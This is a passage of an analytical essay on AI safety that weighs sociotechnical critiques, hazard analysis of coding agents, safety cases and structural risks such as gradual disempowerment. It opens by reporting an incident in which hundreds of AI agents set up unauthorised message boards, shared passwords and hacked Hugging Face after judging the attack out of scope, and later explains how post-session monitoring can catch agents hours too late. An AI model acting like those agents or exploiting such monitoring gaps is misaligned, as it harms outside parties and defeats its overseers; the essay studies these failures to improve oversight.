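A model-level account explains why agents with separate memories and different tasks behaved so similarly. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. One said that training had taught agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers, but METR's investigation didn't cover training. If the tendency is in the weights, closing one message board won't remove it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

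The 95% figure is weaker evidence against the research model than it looks. If 95% of the agents OpenAI launched ran on that model, and agents on both models were equally likely to join the attack, 95% of the attackers would run on it too. To compare the models, an investigator would need to know how many agents on each model had a chance to join.

An organisational account explains how the agents got the opportunity. The test included impossible tasks. OpenAI launched many agents at once, connected them to the same service and gave some of them enough computing budget to run for days. It had also turned off the filters that look for hacking, as the test required. METR thinks those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

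OpenAI had some warning as well. Agents gained administrator access to the shared service in late June, and their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, installed a fresh copy of the service and approved new experiments on 7 July. Agents were leaving messages again the next day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company didn't know at the time that its agents were hacking Hugging Face.

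But none of this explains why an agent that had identified the attack as out of scope went ahead, since many people have had an impossible assignment and a shared message board without breaking into another company. The model's tendency to go ahead also doesn't explain why hundreds of agents attacked the same target on the same day, because they needed the board to share passwords and divide the work.

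Researchers could find out how much each factor contributed by running the same model with solvable tasks, or with impossible tasks but no message board, and then testing other models under the original conditions. METR couldn't do this with the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR wants investigators of such incidents to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and with what safeguards. These findings would provide evidence for both accounts.

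But nobody can run this kind of comparison for every possible team. Five models, four sets of roles, three levels of permission and ten team sizes make 600 arrangements, or 18,000 runs at 30 runs each. Paliskara and colleagues estimate that a single pass through 74 of their scenarios, with every arrangement of agents, takes about 370 hours if run sequentially. A developer can more realistically check whether a model reports that a task is impossible, and whether it continues with something it has identified as forbidden because other agents are doing it. The company that assembles the team knows its roles and permissions, so it can test that particular arrangement.

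## Is the sociotechnical critique too vague to act on?

Nobody can test every possible team of agents or study every person and institution that an AI system might affect, so anyone who follows the critics' advice has to decide which parts of the system's surroundings to include. There is a good case that being told to "take a sociotechnical approach" doesn't help them decide.

### One word, fifteen projects

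The problem is older than the dispute about AI. *Socio-Technical Systems*, a chapter on methods for designing such systems, lists inconsistent terminology as one of the methods' problems, with people disagreeing even about what a socio-technical system is. Many of the methods also reflect the time and place they came from and haven't always worked elsewhere, which resembles the portability trap. Abbas and Michael (2023), in *Socio-Technical Theory*, say the theory's unit of analysis can be an individual, a work system, an organisation, an industry, a nation or a society, which gives an analyst no basis for choosing among them.

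In AI safety, the word "sociotechnical" covers even more. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, by Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, collects 15 proposals, including liability law, support for whistleblowers and experiments on public deliberation. The proposals also include tests of reward models and interpretability, which is research into what happens inside a model. Inclusion was a common theme at the Stanford workshop that Valenzuela and Harding describe. One speaker, Shazeda Ahmed, argued that AI safety had become a community with its own terminology and source texts.

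This breadth is a problem for the claim in *AI safety on whose terms?* that only a sociotechnical approach can limit the dangers of AI. The claim excludes very little alignment research if tests of reward models count as sociotechnical. If only the study of people and institutions counts, the claim is much bolder, but it conflicts with experiments in which improving the model alone reduced harm.

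Researchers sympathetic to the sociotechnical critique have also noticed its vagueness. Dobbe and colleagues wrote in 2021 that AI research "lacks a robust sociotechnical lexicon". In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and concluded that AI safety should welcome people who care about more than human extinction. They also want the field to learn from older kinds of safety engineering. Yet one of the two open questions they highlight is what "sociotechnical AI safety" means for the field, including how to bring social and political considerations into technical work.

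Dönmez and Falenska looked at how researchers use the idea in practice. They searched 37,260 abstracts, published between 2022 and 2025, from the main archive of research on language technology. Keyword searches and then three human readers selected 281 papers on alignment with a sociotechnical focus. Most of these dealt with technical matters and safety constraints, and comparatively few were about whether a model's values suited a whole population. The readers also labelled what each paper was meant to align a model with, and their most common label was "underspecified". They read only titles and abstracts, so some of the full papers may be clearer, and an archive of language technology will contain a lot of technical work. But a developer who turned to these papers for advice on the social side would often not learn what to align a model with.

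The critique can also be hard to prove wrong. If a model passes its tests and later does harm, a critic can say that the tests left out the context, and if it does no harm, the critic can credit the people around it. A developer could also fairly object that being told to study society gives it nothing to act on, since it can retrain a model but can't reform the courts.

These objections are strong when the critique is only a slogan, but weaker when it includes a method that specifies what to examine, who should act on the result and what would count as a mistake.

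### How wide is wide enough?

Selbst and colleagues advise including at least one social element, such as an institution, a legal requirement or something a person might do. This rule is easy to follow badly, since the designer of a risk score could include the clerk who types in the defendant's details and still leave out the judge.

A more useful rule would be to include whatever could change the decision. In the invented court with equal recommendations for both groups, the judges' overrides produced a gap of eight percentage points in detention, so a designer who cares about that gap has to include the judges. If the clerk's typing errors could move the gap by only a tenth of a point, the designer can leave the clerk out. The designer has to estimate each effect before the full study, but a rough estimate is often enough to distinguish effects that differ this much in size.

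In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed evaluating AI in three layers. The first is capability, or what an AI system does in a test. The second is human interaction, or what happens when people use the system. The third is systemic impact, or the system's effect on institutions and society.

In an invented example, a chatbot that tells people whether to see a doctor gives the right advice 95% of the time. Only 70% of users follow its advice, whether it is right or wrong, so about 67% get the right advice and follow it. The chatbot also sends 500 extra people a day to clinics that have room for 300. These numbers measure different layers of the system, and someone different can act on each. The developer can retrain the model, a designer can make the advice clearer, and the health service can add appointments.

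The layers help an evaluator see which kind of evidence is missing. But "systemic impact" still covers effects across all of society, and much of it appears only after release. A developer deciding this week whether to release a model will mostly have evidence from the first layer.

### A hazard analysis for a coding agent

System safety, which Dobbe recommends for AI, has a more detailed procedure called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to an AI agent that writes code inside the imaginary company that developed it. They based the company on public documents from real ones.

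In STPA, analysts set the system's boundary by naming the people whose losses they want to prevent. The system is roughly whatever those people can partly control. Everything else is the environment, which can affect the system but which analysts don't try to redesign. Here the boundary is the company, so the developer can use the results without first reforming society.

The analysts then list unacceptable losses and the hazards (dangerous states of the system) that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of who controls what. In this case, an oversight team and a software engineer can each stop the agent, and the agent controls the code. For each control action, they ask whether it could be dangerous to leave it out, take it, take it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they work out how each unsafe action could happen.

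One path through the analysis looks like this:

| Step | Result for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Loss | People lose control of the company's code or infrastructure |
| Hazard | The safeguards don't match the model's abilities or independence |
| Unsafe action | The oversight team stops the agent after it has already produced harmful output |
| Possible causes | A slow approval procedure, or an alert stuck in a queue |
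| Constraint | The company must detect the mismatch, then strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model |
| Owner | Published frameworks don't name anyone with authority to pause or restrict the model |

Monitoring can catch an agent too late even when every part of the system works. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that reviews an agent's work after a session ends. Where public documents give a figure, a person sees a flagged case about 30 minutes after the session ends. If an agent does something harmful one hour into an eight-hour session, it could take seven and a half hours for anyone to see the alert. Automatic filters may block some of the riskiest actions immediately, but for the rest, even an accurate alert would come too late to prevent the harm.

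Under a related constraint in the analysis, oversight must work faster than the agent can do damage. If it can't, the company must slow the agent down or hold back its output. An engineer could apply this immediately by holding changes to security software until a person has seen any alerts.

Carlucci and colleagues used a companion method to check published plans for missing responsibilities. They found four control actions with no named owner: maintaining the policy on what a model may access, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents to the regulator. The companies may have assigned these jobs without publishing the fact. But a regulator can ask a company who can pause the model, and the company can answer with a name.

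Another of their findings is less firm. They say that the published structure names someone who can expand a model's use but no one who can reduce it, yet their own table gives the same executive role the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The missing authority therefore seems to concern emergency pauses more than restrictions in general.

They acknowledge that other analysts would probably draw a different diagram and find different hazards. They used a language model to generate about 250 ways losses could happen, and another instance to group them into about 30 types. Ranking the hazards by likelihood or severity would require records only the companies have, so they don't rank them, and a safety team with a small budget would still have to decide what to fix first.

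The boundary also has a drawback, because it excludes loss of life. The analysis lists six losses, including revenue and reputation, but Carlucci and colleagues treat deaths as a loss to society, which is outside the frame. The method is manageable partly because it leaves out the catastrophes that many alignment researchers worry about most. A government could do its own analysis with deaths at the top of the list, but its diagram would need to include other developers, regulators and perhaps other countries.

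Labour is another obstacle. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes STPA as rigorous, but treats the amount of work it requires as the main limit on its use. AI can do some of that work, but then the AI tool needs checking too. When the researchers applied STPA to such a tool, one hazard they found was that someone could email a safety report before resolving its errors.

### From a person's privacy to a line of code

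A smaller example shows how a concern about people can become a rule that software enforces. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that manages a calendar. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues. The calendar and email tools both work properly, but the email mentions the appointment.

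Doshi et al. start with the people affected and what they value. The user values privacy and the user's colleagues value prompt notice, so the losses to prevent are a leak and a late message. They derive two rules from these losses: an email must leave out anything private to people other than its recipient, and the agent must email each attendee after every change to an event. Software outside the model would check every tool call against the rules, so enforcement wouldn't depend on the model's memory.

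They tested this design in a mathematical model of the agent and its tools. A program that searches through possible sequences of steps quickly found leaks when the rules were absent. Once the rules were added, it found none among the sequences it could check, and the agent could still reschedule the meeting. The guarantee depends on correct labels, though. If the calendar wrongly marked the appointment as public, the email would pass the check.

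Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with one narrow job because precise safety requirements are hard to state for an agent that does many different jobs. Their method is therefore least helpful for the general-purpose agents that cause the most concern.

### Could the analysis turn out to be wrong?

Some sociotechnical claims lead to predictions that an experiment could refute. Carlucci and colleagues also used a method for finding ways in which ordinary work can erode safety without any single failure. They suggest, for example, that a person who reviews an agent's code will be less independent after reading the agent's explanation of it. Even a careful reviewer may check whether the code does what the explanation says and miss what else it does.

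A company could plant faults in 400 code changes and show reviewers the explanation for a random half of them. If reviewers find 60% of the faults with the explanation and 75% without it, the prediction is right and the company should hide explanations until after a first review. If they find at least as many with it, the prediction is wrong, at least for those reviewers and faults. The second result is quite possible, since a good explanation can also help a reviewer notice that the code doesn't match it.

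Other predictions can be tested using only the company's records. Carlucci and colleagues expect exceptions to access rules to pile up over months while the number of code changes grows faster than the number of reviewers. They also expect a gap in protection when a company switches to a new model, because the company tuned its monitoring to the old one. They dropped another pattern, in which an agent leaks data through side effects, after deciding that the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic. They relied on judgement rather than an experiment, but the decision shows that the method can rule out some patterns.

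The method assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately evaded its monitors would violate that assumption, so a company would still need to test the model for deception.

It is harder to say what would refute a broader institutional analysis. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) offers five "analyst recipes" for studying why an organisation makes its alignment choices. In one version of the first recipe, an analyst counts phrases in company documents, taking "return on investment" as a sign of corporate reasoning and "value for money" as a sign of market reasoning. Anyone can repeat the count, so it improves on an analyst's impression. But treating the phrases as the company's real reasons would be an example of the formalism trap. The last recipe, which connects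 the reasoning to possible harms, is probably where a developer would find something to act on.

### Upstream, downstream and the safety case

Tests of models and studies of their use can also inform each other. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call work on a model's general abilities "upstream" and work on a product in its setting "downstream". The precautions a humanoid robot needs depend on where it works. In a care home, it should limit the force it uses on frail people who move unpredictably. In a factory, the most important precaution may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they approach.

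McDermid and colleagues say that nobody, to their knowledge, has proposed an underlying science for upstream safety. Downstream engineers trace how particular faults lead to harm, while developers of general models mostly test what the models can do. Developers could already use ideas from the engineers' older discipline, such as the common mode failure, in which several safeguards fail in the same way at the same time.

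If three filters each miss 10% of harmful requests and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss one harmful request in 1,000. If the developer built all three on the same model and they miss the same requests, 100 in 1,000 will get through. Testing each filter alone would show a 10% miss rate in both cases. Developers have reason to check whether the filters' mistakes overlap, because the monitors that watch coding agents are often powerful language models themselves.

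Information can also go the other way. An engineer who plans to use a language model to plot routes for an unmanned ship needs to know what the model gets wrong. McDermid and colleagues accept that analysing a part without its context is hard, even for an electric motor, since one car may have a motor for each wheel and another a single motor on the axle. Car makers nevertheless have a standard that allows for such analysis, and anyone doing it has to state their assumptions.

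A safety case is one place to state them. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and AI developers have now adopted the term. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the AI versions have lost much of what made the originals useful.

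In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep revising it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues find that alignment safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished model. They give the example of aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not just because test planes didn't crash. They also criticise a suggestion that arguments about a developer's culture and training matter only for models with low capability, because a more capable model may need a safer organisation around it.

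In one example, an AI safety case supports the claim "no risk of novel cyberattack" with evidence but no argument connecting the two. The argument matters because a model might fail a hacking test for reasons that wouldn't stop a real attacker. Someone has to explain why the test was hard enough, whether the model was trying, and what an attacker could add. Without that explanation, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision the company has already made.

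This is a good criticism of how developers argue for safety, but it doesn't establish that a longer-running safety case would prevent more AI accidents. A company could also write safety documents throughout design without making the system safer.

### Who can look inside, and does any of this reduce harm?

Companies hold much of the evidence these methods need. Carlucci and colleagues want to know how long it takes to act on an alert, how many code changes each reviewer handles, and how old the exceptions to access rules are. They suggest that companies publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence, because publishing all of it could help attackers.

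In late 2026, AI developers began placing outside evaluators in their laboratories, which could make that sort of audit possible. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack afterward, whereas an evaluator already at OpenAI might have asked about the shared message board beforehand. But an evaluator needs permission to see the relevant records and freedom to report on them, and can't appoint someone to a job the company has left empty.

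Better access still wouldn't prove that the methods reduce harm. Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that the hazards they identified occur in practice, and Doshi and colleagues tested their rules only in a mathematical model. *Socio-technical systems* (Baxter and Sommerville, 2011) reports wide agreement that sociotechnical design produces systems that users find more acceptable and that deliver better value, though acceptability is a different outcome from fewer accidents. The paper adds that few people practise sociotechnical design, partly because of problems with the methods.

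In Srinivasan and colleagues' study, adding a safety lead helped teams catch more sepsis cases, which is more direct evidence for one part of the approach. A hazard analysis might have recommended the same change if it had found that no one was responsible for a particular job. However, the researchers did not use STPA to identify the change, and the patients were simulated.

A company that tries to measure a new method's benefit by counting serious accidents will have to wait a long time. If it averages two accidents a year and the method halves the rate, its chance of an accident-free year is about 37%. Without the method the chance would be about 14%, so a single accident-free year is weak evidence that the method works.

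Cases where a team stops an agent too late are probably more common than accidents. A company could introduce hazard analysis in a random half of its engineering teams and count the late stops in each half. It should also plant some harmful actions in both halves, because a team that looks harder for late stops will find more of them. Fewer late stops in the teams using hazard analysis would be good evidence that it improves oversight. Better oversight might still not prevent a catastrophe if the agent can do irreversible damage before even a prompt stop.

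## How much do researchers of structural AI risk already agree with the critics?

A hazard analysis that covers only one company leaves out its rivals, its government and the voters. Some researchers who worry mainly about catastrophe have been studying that wider setting for years. They call the danger structural risk, meaning risk that arises from incentives and interactions among many actors rather than from a single accident or misuse. Few of them started from science and technology studies (STS), but they agree with the critics of alignment research on a good deal.

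### Accidents, misuse and railway timetables

The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to sorting AI dangers into accidents and misuse because both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, either an engineer's mistake or someone's malicious act. Their counterexample is the First World War. On one well-known but disputed account, European railway timetables interlocked so tightly that a country had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This may have pushed defensive governments into war, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

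AI could make war between states more likely. If it helped one state track another's missile submarines, the second state might fear losing its ability to strike back and escalate early in a crisis. The resulting war might not involve any AI system.

Existing pressures can also make AI more dangerous. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned the brake off. Commentators had earlier blamed the car's vision system. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

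Anyone who studied only the car's vision would have fallen into the framing trap. Like Selbst and colleagues, who named the traps the same year, Zwetsloot and Dafoe want social scientists to join the work, though they don't mention the traps. Zwetsloot and Dafoe put more emphasis on agreements between countries, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, because one country's restraint may achieve little.

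Developers have been more ready to recognize structural risks than to work on them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists structural risks beside misuse, misalignment and mistakes. It calls them a much bigger category, in which each risk often needs its own approach, but concentrates on misuse and misalignment. That is reasonable for a technical plan, provided somebody else takes on the rest. There is also less to study so far, and *How are AI agents used?* (2026) describes the structural risks of agents as mostly theoretical.

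The word "structural" has a drawback too. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger complained that "accident" makes a foreseeable disaster sound like bad luck. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger thought this was a good point but worried that people would then just tell developers to be more careful and overlook the incentives against caution.

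### Is any technical advance safe by itself?

Andrew Critch, who wants safety work to include a model of society, has applied similar reasoning to a world with many AI systems. He writes about "robust agent-agnostic processes", which lead to much the same outcome whichever agents carry them out. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats this as essentially the same idea as structural risk. In a story Critch published in 2021, companies hand their management to AI one after another, because companies without AI management lose business. The automated companies trade more and more with each other and eventually use up things people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water. Shutting one down would change little, since a competitor would take its customers.

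In 2024 Critch argued that the safety of any technical advance in AI depends on the society that receives it. An obedient AI can help its user build an unsafe one. Tools for seeing inside a model help developers understand what they are building, which may speed up a race between them. A truthful AI can answer the questions of someone building something dangerous. Critch is worried about human extinction, but this argument is close to Leveson's claim that nobody can judge the safety of software without its context.

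One reader offered a counterexample: researchers had publicly demonstrated how easily people can strip the safeguards from an open model, which the reader thought was clearly good for safety. Another reader pointed out that this work was good because it was public. If only an untrustworthy company had the results, it could use them to strip the safeguards itself.

The best objection in the discussion came from a reader who argued that Critch's conclusion depends on how people define alignment. If an AI destroys the world because someone told it to, this reader would still say that alignment succeeded. Someone who thinks that AI with badly specified goals is a much bigger danger than AI that obeys the wrong people can reasonably work on obedience without knowing who will use the AI, because the work helps in expectation, even if it isn't guaranteed to help.

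That seems right, and most useful engineering meets only this weaker standard. But comparing the two dangers partly requires a judgement about society, because the answer depends on who would control an obedient AI. So the objector also needs a rough social model, though it can be much simpler than the one Critch wants.

### The ditch of danger

In a talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger explains that each developer has too little reason to contribute to preventing extinction, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they contribute. He imagines a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars but has a one in a million chance of killing everybody. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected 8,000 deaths, nearly all of them among people other than the owner. If 100,000 such systems were in use and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one would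 kill everybody would be about 9.5%.

Better alignment can make this worse before it makes it better, a pattern Krueger calls the "ditch of danger". Nobody wants to deploy a system that ignores instructions, but as alignment improves, the system becomes useful enough to sell before its developers understand it well enough to trust it. Nielsen made a similar point about alignment making AI easier to sell, but Krueger's argument leaves open that enough further progress would produce a system people could trust.

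Even then, he doubts that society would cope. If everyone woke up a thousand times smarter tomorrow, people would start exploiting weaknesses in laws and customs that nobody is clever enough to exploit now. If the head of one AI company were the only person to wake up smarter, that person would have enormous power. AI aligned with its users could resemble the first case, and AI aligned with its developer could resemble the second.

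Krueger also told his audience of safety researchers that the AI ethics community had relevant expertise and that, as far as he could tell, nobody in the safety community really understood that expertise.

### How small harms could add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) tries to connect the two communities' concerns. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. On the "decisive" hypothesis, the catastrophe happens abruptly, usually because of a superintelligence. In the standard example, an AI told to make paperclips stops people from switching it off and turns the world's resources into paperclips. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken society until something it would once have survived makes it collapse.

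Kasirzadeh's example of a catastrophe that doesn't require a superintelligence is set in 2040, after years of manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, job losses and violations of rights. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust the news can't agree on what is happening, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

Kasirzadeh acknowledges that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, but she argues that the modern world is much more connected and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted it. The pandemic only partly supports her argument, because most of the systems it disrupted recovered.

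Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues from sociology and STS that scenarios like this wrongly include only feedback that makes things worse. A small invented model shows how much this matters. In it, society can at first withstand a shock of size 10, and AI does 0.5 units of new damage every year.

| What happens to earlier damage | Shock society can withstand after 7 years | Later |
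|---|---|---|
| It stays as it is | 6.5 | Reaches zero in year 20 |
| It grows by a fifth each year | 3.5 | Reaches zero in year 9 |
| People repair a fifth of it each year | 8.0 | Never falls below 7.5 |

A shock of size 5 in year 7 would cause a collapse only in the middle row. Jedlička is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and argues that society gradually loses its ability to correct itself. But the conclusion depends on the repair rate, which nobody has measured.

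### Gradual disempowerment, step by step

Jan Kulveit, Krueger and colleagues described a slower danger in 2025. In "gradual disempowerment", people lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI having to seize power:

1. Companies replace workers with AI, then managers, because companies that don't are less competitive.
2. Governments no longer need their citizens' labour, so they have less reason to represent them.
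3. AI produces more of what people read and watch, which shapes what they want and may make it harder for them to organise.
4. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. People without an income have less political influence, for example, and a government that ignores them is less likely to protect their income.
5. The loss becomes global and permanent, and people may eventually be unable to secure what they need to live.

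The second step rests on bargaining power. A general strike threatens most of a government's budget if 70% of its revenue depends on people's work, but if that share falls to 10%, the government could wait the strikers out.

Every AI in this scenario might do exactly what its owner wants, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent the outcome. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) extends the worry to AI that people can still switch off, because a company may be unable to afford to use a working off switch. Sharma and colleagues suggest that an earlier stage may involve teams of people and AI. Such teams could outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work reflected human values less well.

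### Could everyone lose power?

In the most detailed reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson says he thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people in power. People might stop earning wages, but some would still own companies and collect the profits, and governments could tax any income that AI earned. As long as people had the money, they would also decide which culture sold. The few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming, and they would have strong reasons to coordinate. Davidson guesses that all humans being disempowered even with alignment solved is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

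Kulveit answered that people can keep formal power while losing real power. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends it. AI in a ministry might likewise serve the institution while the minister only signs the paperwork. Another reader objected that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed and James II was deposed, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one.

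Living on profits is also less secure than it sounds. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but someone whose labour is worthless depends entirely on the state to protect their property. Good advice also won't help people who don't want it, and in Davidson's own best case for the theory, people increasingly choose AI that plays down the danger.

Davidson's reply is persuasive against the claim that *everyone* would lose power. But everyone outside the few dozen could still lose it, and he accepts that gradual disempowerment could lead to that outcome. He also argues that a slow process leaves time to respond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives this argument some support. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have also lost every realistic means of recovering their influence, so dependence on AI alone doesn't meet its definition.

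Jedlička has a different complaint, that society in these scenarios slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. Workers might organise, governments might split into rival blocs, and the expectation of powerful AI might cause upheaval before the AI existed, just as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank. In a sociologist's view, then, structural researchers can study institutions at length and still leave out what people do when they see trouble coming. Adding conflict to these scenarios wouldn't necessarily make the future safer, but it would make a smooth decline less likely.

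### Two schools compared

The table describes tendencies, and several researchers belong partly to both schools.

| | Sociotechnical critics | Structural risk researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Harm they stress | Unfair treatment, loss of redress, damage to institutions | War, extinction, permanent loss of human influence |
| Agency they ascribe to AI | Usually little, since people and institutions use it | From none, as with the railways, to AI that pursues its own goals |
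| Main concern in time | Injustice now | Loss of control later |
| Sources they draw on | STS, law, system safety | Political science, economics, systems analysis |
| Remedies they favour | Rights to contest decisions, participation, sometimes building nothing | International agreements, regulation, shared monitoring, slower development |

Kasirzadeh suggests two reasons for the split between research on existential risk and research on AI ethics. Existential risk research developed around theories of goal-seeking agents, while ethics research covered many other kinds of AI. Prominent figures in existential risk also held views that some people in AI ethics found objectionable or irrelevant, such as longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future.

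Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, would put both groups in one field, covering all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that the field's boundary matters because it affects who works together, who gets funding and whom governments consult. A shared field would help with all of that, but its members would still have to decide how to divide funding between work on biased hiring software and work on loss of control.

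The researchers and the critics might also disagree about what "humanity's influence" means. "How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?" describes it on a scale from 0 to 1 and acknowledges that this leaves open how influence is distributed. If one person in ten has an influence of 0.9 and the rest have 0.1, the average is 0.18, the same as if everyone had 0.18. A critic of alignment would immediately notice the inequality and point out that many people have little control to lose.

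### What would they still disagree about?

One remaining disagreement is about values, so no experiment could settle it. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to well-aligned AI, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. A critic who cares about procedure can accept that the AI would make better decisions and still object, because people would lose their right to contest those decisions.

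The most important factual disagreement is over whether a single misaligned AI could do irreversible harm on its own. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective assumes that in many situations, changing one actor's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. Whether that is true of AI depends on how the risk is spread among developers.

Suppose ten developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 18%, and making one developer perfectly safe only reduces it to 17%. If instead one developer is far ahead and has a 15% chance, while the other nine have 0.3% each, the total is about 17%, but making the leader's AI safe cuts it to under 3%. So people who expect one system to pull far ahead have good reason to concentrate on that system, while people who expect many similar systems have more reason to work on rules that bind everyone.

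Both kinds of work can help in either case. Competition may have pushed the leader to take a 15% risk. If all ten similar developers adopted a technique that halved each developer's risk, the total would fall from 18% to just under 10%.

Krueger expects something messier than either case, with many kinds of AI connected by people who don't understand all the parts. He dislikes the phrase "the AGI code" because it implies there will be one program to get right. Davidson, by contrast, considers power-seeking AI a more plausible threat than gradual disempowerment. The attack on Hugging Face is hard to classify as the work of one system or many, since hundreds of agents took part but nearly all were copies of one model.
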